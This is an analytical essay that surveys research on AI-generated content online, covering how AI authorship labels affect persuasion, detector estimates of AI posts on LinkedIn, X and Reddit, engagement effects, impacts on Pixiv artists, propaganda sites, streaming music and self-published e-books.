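*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, read a message of about 100 words in favour of it, and rated it again. Few people hold firm views on the proposals used, such as paying salaries to college athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that an expert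 AI model had generated the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

Of the participants shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown the human label. The test of belief was generous, because participants also passed if they had not questioned the authorship before the survey mentioned it (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought it was AI-generated, and the rest were unsure.

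The preprint also gives the averages for each group, all on scales from 0 to 100:

| Stated author | Rise in support | Judged accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| None given | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. After adjusting for the policy and for people's starting views, the AI label reduced support for a message by 1.04 points compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.89 to a gain of 0.80. The data rule out a large reduction, but not a modest one. When the researchers excluded participants who had failed the belief check, the estimated reduction grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about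 3 points.

This supports the same-harm argument for one kind of post, a short factual case for a policy. Readers who thought a machine had written the message found it about as convincing as readers who credited a human expert, so its effect seems to have come mainly from the words. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with roughly similar results. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI did worse at changing what people intended to do.

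Images may differ from text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Fisher's account of photographs offers a likely reason. People trust a photograph because a camera responds to the light in front of it, a reason for trust that a written argument never had. Learning that no camera was involved removes that reason.

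Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include two expert sources and a quotation in every message, so a reader could rely on the Food and Drug Administration or a named climate scientist and hardly think about the author. Both labels also included the word "expert". The messages did not show an author's name, face or earlier posts, and none claimed personal experience. The experiment did not test posts that rely on the author's identity or experience as evidence, or the effect of seeing hundreds of generated messages instead of one.

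### Where the harm lies

Some posts cause the same harm whoever wrote them, because the harm comes from what they say or show. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The sodium bromide would have poisoned him just as badly if the advice had come from a stranger on a forum. The source did matter afterwards, because his doctors could not retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. A public post at least leaves a text that others can find and correct, although people who scroll past it may never learn whether a person or an AI wrote it.

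Intimate fakes are another case where the same-harm argument is strongest. The woman in the picture suffers the same humiliation whether someone made it with an AI model or photo-editing software. Fisher and colleagues note that genuine footage involves a further breach of trust, but that is a difference between real and fake images, not between methods of faking them. AI does make it easier to create new victims. In a Lawfare discussion, Elissa Redmiles describes many instances of people using Grok, the AI system built into X, to sexualise others by tagging their accounts or replying to their posts. Each victim still has the same complaint as before, and the same rule covers it.

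The view that the harm is the same whoever wrote the post is harder to defend for posts that claim personal experience. For example, a product review might say, "The handle of this kettle came off after a week and I burned my hand." This review could have come about in four ways.

| | A person typed it | A model generated it |
|---|---|---|
| The accident happened | Honest review | Honest review in borrowed words |
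| The accident never happened | Fake review | Fake review |

The words are identical in all four cases, but only the reviews in the bottom row deceive the reader. Step 3 is therefore false for reviews, because the harm depends on whether anyone actually burned their hand. Whether AI wrote the review is still the wrong test, since a ban on AI-generated reviews would remove an honest one from a customer who writes poor English and miss a fake one typed by a rival's employee.

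An invented illness story works the same way, but with higher stakes. Readers may change their own treatment because of it, or spend an evening comforting a patient who doesn't exist. A patient who asks a model to help describe her chemotherapy doesn't wrong readers in this way. The AI label would probably matter more here than it did for college salaries, since a model has no illness to report. Readers' emotional reactions are a poor guide to whether they believe a story. Weedon and colleagues report research led by Nina Lutz at the University of Washington, which found that slop can sometimes feel meaningful even to people who know that AI generated it.

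A fake friend may do harm even if nothing is wrong with the messages themselves. Imagine a widow who writes every evening to an account that presents itself as another widow. The replies are kind, the practical advice is sound, and a moderator who read the whole exchange could find nothing to object to except the claim to be a widow. But the widow has been confiding in someone who doesn't exist, and she might have spent those evenings getting to know a real person.

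People can fake a friendship without AI. Willison quotes the journalist Jason Koebler on Reddit threads where people give "heartfelt advice" to an account that a marketing firm runs. An employee who reads a widow's confidences in order to sell her something may wrong her more than unattended software would. So AI origin doesn't always make a false friendship worse, but it lets one operator keep up thousands of them without anyone reading the replies.

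There is some evidence that people are more influenced in conversation by a partner they believe is human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. That was a good outcome, but a scammer could use the same effect. Gallegos and colleagues cite conversational research that found no significant difference between human and AI labels, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

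An account that declares itself a bot doesn't deceive the widow about whom she is writing to, and she may still want to talk to it. Fisher and colleagues would let platforms remove bots that hide what they are, even when their posts break no content rule. This rule would protect her, but it depends on who is behind the account, not on what the messages say.

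## How much of what people see is AI-generated, and does it win more attention?

The objection that a network can absorb one bad post but not ten thousand depends on how much AI-generated content people see. Most current figures come from companies that sell AI detectors and so have an interest in finding a lot of it. The figures also cover text much better than pictures or video.

### AI text in social media feeds

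Pangram, one of these companies, makes a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll past them. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports the extension's findings from about its first two months, starting in late April 2026. Users who agreed to share their results supplied 1,002,627 posts from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Pangram counted each post once and left out posts under 50 words, which are too short for its detector to judge.

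The detector classed 13.8% of these posts as fully AI-generated, and 25.7% of those longer than 250 words. LinkedIn accounted for about a third of the posts but 62% of the AI-generated ones, so the overall share depends heavily on which networks Pangram's users visited.

GPTZero, a rival company, has newer figures from its own extension. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that users scanned 43 million posts on nine platforms between February and October 2026. From July to October, GPTZero flagged 18% of the scanned posts on five networks as AI. The table compares these results with Pangram's figures for short and long posts, from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. The GPTZero column covers only those five networks.

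| Network | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, all scanned posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

GPTZero finds more AI content on LinkedIn than Pangram does, although their figures are almost the same. Pangram's 41% is for long posts, while GPTZero's 42% is for posts of every length it scanned. It is hard to tell why GPTZero finds more, because the companies use different detectors and sample different users, and their data cover different months.

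News reports of Pangram's study give very different figures for X from the same data. Spero's original report puts the share of fully AI-generated posts at 10.0% across X. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* gives roughly a third, but only for posts over 250 words. The claim that nearly half of X is AI refers only to "articles", a separate long format on X, of which 23.9% were fully AI-generated and another 22.9% mixed human and AI writing. The 10.0% figure is the best one for X in general, although it leaves out the many posts shorter than 50 words.

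On Reddit, 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion were AI-generated, while 98.1% of replies were human-written. Reddit's overall AI-generated share was only 4.4% because replies made up 72% of what Pangram scanned there. A post was about five times as likely to be AI-generated as a reply of similar length, so length doesn't explain the gap. People who scroll through Reddit without opening the discussions probably see a share closer to 11.6%.

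Spero told 404 Media, where Pangram used to advertise, that he considers the figures a lower bound. People who install a detector probably care more than most about avoiding AI posts, and may already have blocked or muted the accounts that publish them. That is plausible, but some people may also install a detector because their feeds are full of AI text. Pangram also counts each post once, whether one user saw it or 500 did. Its data therefore measure the AI-generated share of the distinct posts that reach people's screens, and the share of their reading time spent on AI posts could be higher or lower.

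A high share of AI text also doesn't mean a high share of slop. Spero notes that people seem more willing to let AI write for them on a professional network, under their real names, than on anonymous ones. Many AI-generated LinkedIn posts may be like the manager's post in the first section, which a model wrote but a named person agreed with and published.

GPTZero's figures also show fast growth, though some of it may come from adding Facebook to the sample. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that the AI-generated share of posts rose from about 10% in February to 19% in July. The February figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the July figure also includes YouTube and Facebook, where the AI share is 25%. Since July the overall share has stayed between 18% and 19%.

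### Web pages, videos and images

The Pew Research Center measured a more reliable trend on the wider web by applying one method to several years of pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among .com pages, the average share rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026. The share on .edu and .gov pages was about 1%.

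Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random selection, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods. The snapshots also tend to miss pages that require a login, which would include much of what people post on social networks.

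The similar figures from Pew (10%) and Pangram (13.8%) measure different things. Pew counted pages that AI had substantially edited, while Pangram's figure covers only posts that were entirely AI-generated. Pew also counted pages whether or not anyone visited them. The two studies are not fully independent, because Pew used a detector that Pangram had released for research.

Research cited by the marketing news site PPC Land classed 21% of the videos that YouTube Shorts showed to new users as AI slop and 33% as "brainrot", another kind of low-quality content. A new account has no viewing history, so these figures reflect YouTube's default choices and may not match what regular users see. The 21% excludes any AI-generated videos that the researchers did not consider slop.

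AI-generated still images are easiest to count on a network that requires creators to label them, as Pixiv, a Japanese network for illustrators, has done since October 2022. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei, 2024) draws on 15.2 million artworks uploaded to Pixiv from January 2022 to early January 2024. Creators had marked nearly 2.5 million of them, or 16.2%, as AI-generated. This figure is too old and too specific to anime-style art to be used as an estimate for Instagram or Facebook today.

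### Do AI-assisted posts get more engagement?

The best evidence on whether AI helps a post get attention is from LinkedIn. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) covers 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors between June 2025 and February 2026. The researchers bought access to a commercial database of LinkedIn activity, so unlike Pangram and GPTZero, they did not depend on people who had installed a detector.

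Pangram's research detector gave each post a score from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. Recent posts averaged 0.504, but LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.390, so the detector must partly be measuring a style that people also use. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote half the post.

Popular authors may use AI more or less than others for all sorts of reasons, so the main analysis compares each author's posts with that same author's other posts. This was possible for 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had at least two. In simplified form, the result was:

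log(1 + engagement) = 0.152 × (post's AI score − author's average AI score) + adjustments for the author, audience size, month and weekday

A post that scored 0.1 above its author's average got about 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments), with 1.5% more reactions and 1.9% more comments. The median post got 76 reactions and comments, so 1.5% is about one extra response. An increase in score from 0 to 1, much larger than the usual differences between posts, would correspond to only about 16% more engagement.

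Wu and colleagues then looked at ten features that might distinguish the higher-scoring posts: length, links, hashtags, emoji, bulleted lines, how positive the post was, whether it ended with a question, and whether it asked readers to comment, share or follow. Together these accounted for 92.4% of the association between AI score and engagement. Length alone accounted for 59.9%, and links for 34.0%.

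The calculation multiplies how much each feature changes with the AI score by how much engagement changes with the feature:

- **Length.** A post that scored 0.1 higher was about 3.0% longer. Each extra 1% of length went with about 0.31% more engagement, so the extra words account for roughly 0.9% more engagement.
- **Links.** The same post was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to contain a link. Posts with links got 17% less engagement, so having fewer of them accounts for roughly another 0.5%.

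These two add up to 1.4 of the 1.5%. With all ten features held constant, the AI score had almost no association with overall engagement, but it still had a small one with comments, of about 0.5% for each 0.1 on the score.

Wu and colleagues compared posts by different authors, holding length, topic, links, follower numbers and several other things constant. Posts that scored 0.1 higher got about 2.6% less engagement than other people's posts, although they still got more comments. Follower numbers were missing for most posts, so this comparison is weaker than the one within authors. It still suggests that people who use AI heavily don't outperform everyone else, even though their AI-assisted posts do slightly better than their other posts.

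### What happened when authors used more AI

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors with at least four posts. They compared the first and second halves of each author's posting period. The table shows the average changes for three groups of these authors.

| Change in average AI score | Authors | Engagement per post | Words per post | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | 6,616 | +5.6% | +6.8% | +10.7% |
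| Changed by less than 0.02 | 9,460 | +1.9% | +1.3% | −5.7% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | 6,314 | −6.4% | −4.1% | +4.5% |

Across all 44,936 authors, a 0.1 rise in the average score went with only 1.7% more posts. This is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the 10.7% increase in posts among authors whose scores rose, because authors whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often.

The typical author in this analysis had seven posts, so the average for each half often rests on three or four. One unusually polished post can put someone in the group whose scores rose, even if their habits haven't changed in a lasting way. That group's average went from 0.412 to 0.579, while the average for the group whose scores fell went from 0.580 to 0.414. Chance variation could produce some of this near-symmetry. The engagement results are more consistent, since the two groups moved in opposite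 directions and the group whose scores barely changed fell in between.

### What each side can take from the LinkedIn study

People who call AI content an old problem can point to the ten features, because a person who writes a longer post and leaves out the link could expect much the same gain without AI. Asking for comments also still works, as it did on Facebook in 2017. LinkedIn posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them than the same author's other posts. One post promised to send something to readers who commented "TRUST". Such requests were too rare to explain much of the overall association, but people can make them without AI. LinkedIn could discourage padded posts, whether written by people or AI, by no longer rewarding length.

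The other side can reply that AI makes it much easier to produce posts with the features that go with engagement. A model can turn one sentence into 200 words in seconds, whereas a person would need more time and more to say. So even if the feed treats every post alike, authors have a new reason to fill it with longer posts. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that authors have an incentive to use AI even if the result is worse for everyone who reads LinkedIn.

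Both readings depend on the extra length having caused the extra engagement. The study can't show that, because nobody assigned authors at random to write with or without AI. Suppose a consultant announcing a new business spends more time than usual on the post, asks a model to improve it, and tells her colleagues to look out for it. The post gets more reactions than her others, but mostly because it was important news and she promoted it. Comparing her posts only with each other rules out differences between her and other consultants, but this post still differs from her others in more than the use of AI. Wu and colleagues give a similar example, in which authors use AI more when they care more about a post going viral.

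The study also doesn't separate the effect of LinkedIn's ranking software from that of readers' choices. Posts with links may get less engagement because the software shows them to fewer people, or because readers click the link and don't return to like the post. If the software is responsible, LinkedIn could fix the problem itself, but changing how readers behave would be harder.

More engagement doesn't mean that readers got more out of a post either. A post twice as long as the author's other posts received 24% more engagement, but it also takes about twice as long to read, so readers may be spending more time for each post they like. Leaving out a link can also make a post worse, since a link often lets people check a claim. The LinkedIn data don't measure whether posts were accurate, or whether people learned from them or were glad to have read them. Wu and colleagues cite a June 2026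 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 49% of US consumers said that generative AI had made content quality worse. People can believe that about content in general and still press "like" on an AI-assisted post, especially if they don't know that AI was involved.

### What happened to human artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a useful early case because AI images arrived there suddenly and most were tagged as AI-generated. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Between October 2022 and May 2023, new uploads rose from a weekly peak of about 130,000 to about 200,000, but comments did not increase. With about 50% more artworks and the same number of comments, the average artwork would have received about a third fewer comments.

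In Wei's data, most of the growth came from newcomers. By April 2023, accounts less than a year old produced almost half of all artworks, and more than half of those were AI-generated. The data don't show a few people flooding the site, since the median AI creator uploaded five artworks and the median human creator four. These findings fit the idea that the new thing about AI is who can make such content.

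AI images won less attention overall than other images. They received about a fifth of all views, roughly eight percentage points below their share of uploads, and only 12% of comments. But their share of bookmarks, which people use to save work they like, matched their share of uploads. Wei takes this as evidence that AI images were not simply spam.

The typical AI image got more views than the typical human artwork, but the most popular 1% of human artworks got about three times as many views as the top 1% of AI images. Beginners and hobbyists were therefore more at risk of losing attention to AI images than famous artists were. Subjects also became less varied, and the share of adult images grew from about 20% to over 30%.

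The number of new creators who posted only human-made work fell by about 4%, from 69,326 in early 2022 to 66,463 a year later. A drop that small could have other causes, and long-established accounts seemed as active as before, so Wei's evidence that AI drove people away was weak overall.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) later found a stronger effect among established Pixiv artists who had not made AI their main tool. After the launch of a major image generator, illustrators posted significantly less, and their illustrations received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, probably because characters and scenes were hard to keep consistent from panel to panel with AI. This difference makes it less likely that people were just losing interest in Pixiv. Wei grouped accounts by age and included artists who had started using AI, so steady totals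 could have hidden a decline among those who had not.

Something similar happened on DeviantArt, another art network, which added its own image generator in November 2022. Lin (2024) estimates in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists who did not use AI published 21% fewer works afterwards, relative to people who posted physical crafts. But on the same day, DeviantArt also began including artists' work in AI training data by default. Some artists may have stopped posting to keep their work out of the training data, rather than because they were losing viewers to AI images.

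A platform's apparent stance on AI may also affect how active creators are. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. In both cases, artists may have been responding partly to whether they felt welcome.

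These findings are a problem for the same-harm argument because the harm they show doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. Pixiv labeled AI-generated images, let viewers hide them and ranked them separately from human work, but many illustrators still posted less. Even if a moderator found nothing wrong with any single AI image, people who like human illustrations would still have fewer new ones to look at.

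Viewers may gain something in exchange. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Goldberg and Lam of an online image marketplace. After AI images arrived, the number of human-made images for sale fell sharply, but buyers often preferred the AI images and had more variety and better quality to choose from. Someone who needs a picture for a brochure may not care who made it. On Pixiv, where people also follow artists and talk to them, AI images received far fewer comments than human ones. Wei suspects that viewers saw less point in writing to someone with less connection to the picture.

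## Does cheaper production make it a different problem?

Human illustrators on Pixiv lost attention to AI images that moderators had no reason to remove. People who think quantity matters argue more generally that a network can get worse just by receiving more bad posts, even if no post is worse than before.

### A filter that works as well as it ever did

Suppose a network receives 1,000 good posts and 1,000 bad ones a day. Its filter stops 95% of the bad posts and none of the good ones, so 50 bad posts get through and make up about 5% of the feed. Then bad posts become so cheap to make that the network receives 20,000 of them a day.

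| Bad posts submitted | Share the filter stops | Bad posts in the feed | Bad share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 99% | 200 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 99.75% | 50 | 5% |

The filter is as accurate as before, but half the feed is now bad. To get back to 50 bad posts in the feed, the filter would have to miss only one bad post in 400 instead of one in 20. Networks usually catch more bad posts by making the filter stricter, which tends to block more good posts too. AI might also help people write more good posts, but the network would need twenty times as many as before to bring the bad share back to 5%.

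The arithmetic would be the same if a content farm with enough writers had sent the 20,000 posts, so a defender of the same-harm argument can say that the problem is volume, whoever produces it. That may well be right about the remedy. But the defender then concedes that the tool matters in one way, because AI is why there are 20,000 bad posts rather than 1,000.

The example also assumes that every post that passes the filter gets an equal place in the feed. Many platforms instead test each new post on a few people before showing it to more. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models this test as uploads multiply. If uploads grow tenfold, the platform can give each video a tenth as many test viewers, which makes the test less reliable. Or it can keep the number of test viewers per video the same, but then people spend ten times as much of their viewing time on untested videos, which would be all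 of it if they started at 10%.

Even an accurate test can promote mostly mediocre videos when good ones are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 uploads are good and the rest are mediocre, and the test promotes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the mediocre ones. It promotes 45 good videos and 95 mediocre ones, so about a third of the promoted videos are good. If another 9,000 mediocre uploads arrive, the same test promotes 995 mediocre videos and the same 45 good ones.

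In the paper's model, the top pool of videos stays almost entirely good when uploads grow as much as threefold, but only about 12% of it is good when they grow tenfold. Nishal and colleagues suspected this kind of threshold. The growth in uploads is an assumption, though, so the model doesn't show that any real platform has reached that point.

### Posting until something spreads

404 Media explains its "brute force" comparison with the example of a hacker who guesses a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. Spammers similarly post from thousands of accounts, often several times a day from each. In this view, the clips are made for the software that selects which of them people see.

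The economics are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose each clip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking off, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* clips takes off is then:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each clip independently has a 0.1% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit is about 63% for 1,000 clips and about 95% for 3,000. If a hit earns €100 and the other clips earn nothing, the average clip earns 10 cents. Nobody would spend an hour editing a video for 10 cents, but if a clip costs one cent to make, making thousands is profitable. Cheaper production therefore helps existing spammers work faster and also makes it worthwhile to produce clips that nobody would have bothered with before.

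The comparison with PINs understates the problem, because a hacker learns very little from a wrong PIN, while spammers can learn from posts that fail. Weedon and colleagues describe organised groups that post large amounts of edgy material within the rules, then put their resources into whichever niche the algorithm rewards.

The student in Ouagadougou who made the fake French coup video worked in much the same way, on a smartphone. After his motivational videos failed, he made videos of a man turning into a snake, a rain of whales, and lions attacking pedestrians in Paris. His highest-earning video, which made about €10, showed a man putting his head into a futuristic haircutting machine. He then made a video of a fake coup in Benin and reused the format for France. The French video earned him only €7, and he went on to advertise lessons in AI video for about €10 an hour. With earnings this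 small, the method makes sense only if each video costs almost nothing to make.

Trying different content until something works is an old tactic. Twinmark, the clickbait company in the Philippines, tried celebrity news before it settled on Duterte, but it needed employees to do this.

Judging a post can also take far more work than making one. A model can write the onion post in seconds, but a moderator has to look up whether onions treat infections and has no practical way to find out whether the grandmother existed. At one minute per post, checking the 2,000 daily posts in the first filter example would take about 33 hours, and checking the 21,000 in the second would take 350. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that the burden of countering such harms may fall on fact-checkers, journalists and platforms instead of the AI companies.

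Software can judge posts cheaply too. Facebook's clickbait filter, for example, looked for phrases typical of clickbait. This works when the fault is visible in the wording, but it is less promising for slop in general, since even professional copy-editors seldom agreed on which texts were slop.

### The case that supply hardly matters

The best-known argument against worrying about volume comes from Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?* They argue that producing more misinformation will increase its spread only if people want more than they can already find, and they see no evidence that people do. False stories were already free and plentiful, and most went unnoticed.

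The average internet user consumed very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users consumed most of it. Those users had the same access as everyone else, but they were more likely to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

Attention is also limited. Someone with time for 100 posts a day will still read about 100 when uploads multiply, and most people get their news from a handful of familiar outlets. Better fakes wouldn't make much difference either. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to gain the advantage. They admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that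 the effects could be worse elsewhere.

Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether generative AI gives bad actors new abilities or only lowers their costs. For disinformation, they concluded that it mostly lowers the cost of making content, which was never the expensive step. Getting a false post into people's feeds costs far more. One of their examples is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and affected the stock market in 2023. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing could have been used instead. The hoax worked because the hoaxer's Twitter account had a blue check, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared the post.

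They made exceptions for fake intimate images and for scams that use a cloned voice. Either can ruin someone's life without reaching a large audience, so the difficulty of spreading content widely doesn't protect victims. They also counted real-time voice cloning as a new ability.

### How the sceptics have fared since

The sceptics have been mostly right about elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects of AI many people had predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that other influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. They also cite an experiment in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If that many messages barely change how people vote, adding more AI-written ones probably won't change it much either.

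Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect that most people will still consume little political news and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than change them. But they think the effects will be greatest where AI removes limits on what less capable groups can produce and monitor, and where states control the technology. An investigator at the company Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence services. So the sceptics can be right about persuasion even if AI changes who can run a campaign.

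The claim that people see little false content looks weaker for TikTok. Research listed by the Social Science Research Council estimated that misinformation and disinformation made up about 25% of TikTok posts in October 2025, up from about 20% in an earlier round. The researchers weighted posts by exposure, so the figure reflects what people saw. But it depends heavily on which posts they sampled, and it includes falsehoods made without AI.

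A bigger limitation is that the sceptics were writing about false claims and political persuasion, while most slop isn't misinformation and doesn't try to persuade anyone. People who wanted a false story about an election could already find one. Presumably nobody was looking for a spider that turns into a giraffe, yet that clip drew an enormous audience. A feed can show people a video they never asked for, and they may watch because it is strange. Demand still matters, but only in that people have to choose not to scroll past.

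In their 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expected synthetic video to do well on networks like TikTok, where software recommends clips for their content regardless of who made them. They expected this even if the clips were mindless and people wouldn't subscribe to see more. This suggests that distribution isn't always the expensive step. A spammer has to build or buy an audience on a network where people mostly see accounts they follow, but a network that recommends strangers' clips provides a free audience for any clip that does well in early testing.

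OpenAI's Sora app suggests that people have limited interest in AI video on its own. The app filled its feed with generated clips. Its user count peaked at about a million, then fell below 500,000, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Weedon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that synthetic content does well when a feed mixes it with human posts but struggles as a separate product. One app is limited evidence for that, and Sora was also losing roughly $1 million a day and raising copyright problems.

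### More articles from a propaganda site

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of cheaper production at DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to an influence operation with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, mostly word for word. Around 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. The researchers could date the change because parts of the model's instructions sometimes appeared in the published text.

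The team collected the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Output had slowed in the two months before the site adopted AI, so they used the busier period before that as a stricter baseline. Compared with that period, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI. The range of topics within articles also widened, with the average score on a measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45.

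To test persuasiveness, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

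So the operators published much more with no clear loss in persuasiveness, even compared with copying articles, which was already cheap. Copying limited them to sites that shared their slant, whereas a model could add the slant to a story from a mainstream outlet. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time, such as by adding staff. They also didn't measure how many people read what the site published.

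The operation may not have needed many people to read most of these articles. Their likely purpose was to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that people would believe the dozen or more invented stories the operation planted among them. One of those stories claimed that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. In this kind of campaign, extra articles can therefore be useful even if nobody reads them. The sceptics' point that nobody sees most misinformation is true here, but it doesn't account for this use.

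### Half the uploads and a sliver of the listening

On music streaming services, AI-generated tracks can make up a large share of uploads but a small share of listening. Wendel (2026), writing for the streaming service Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, real listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

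This is weaker evidence for the view that demand decides than it looks, because Deezer removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. The low share of streams therefore can't show that listeners would ignore AI music if Deezer recommended it like other music. The two figures also cover different music, since the uploads are all new while the streams include decades of older songs. It would be fairer to compare new AI tracks with new human ones.

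Many people have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. In Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), 74% of streaming users didn't think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but according to Deezer's internal data, 57% of people had some. According to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*, 43% of people who switch to Deezer from other services already have AI tracks in their playlists. Presumably one track is enough to count, so these people may listen to very little AI music.

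Tracks that hardly anyone plays still cost money to store and check. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would start deleting tracks linked to fraud and tracks nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*).

### What happened to the market for books

In the book market, a growing supply of AI text reached buyers. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre fiction e-books sold on Amazon. The books came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether it contained AI text. The researchers used daily sales records to compare the books' sales in the first 90 days after release, plus advance orders.

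| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% of the book | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with a lot of AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, as the sceptics would expect. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful title brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales.

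Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that these books diluted the market, meaning that sales and revenue grew more slowly than the number of titles. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Those figures probably exaggerate the effect. The sample includes only books released since January 2023, so in later quarters it contains many older titles whose sales have already peaked.

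Their comparison of the first 90 days avoids this problem. Revenue per selling book rose for books released in 2024, but for those released in 2025 it was lower than in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. Human authors also earned less per book, so the average didn't fall only because weak AI books had joined the market. The exception was the group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where revenue for books with no detected AI text rose by 35%.

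This is a serious problem for the argument from limited attention. Simon, Altay and Mercier use it to show that extra supply won't make people consume much more, and that may be true of books as well. But if readers' time and money are limited, some of what an AI-written romance earns may come at the expense of other authors, even if people don't read more overall.

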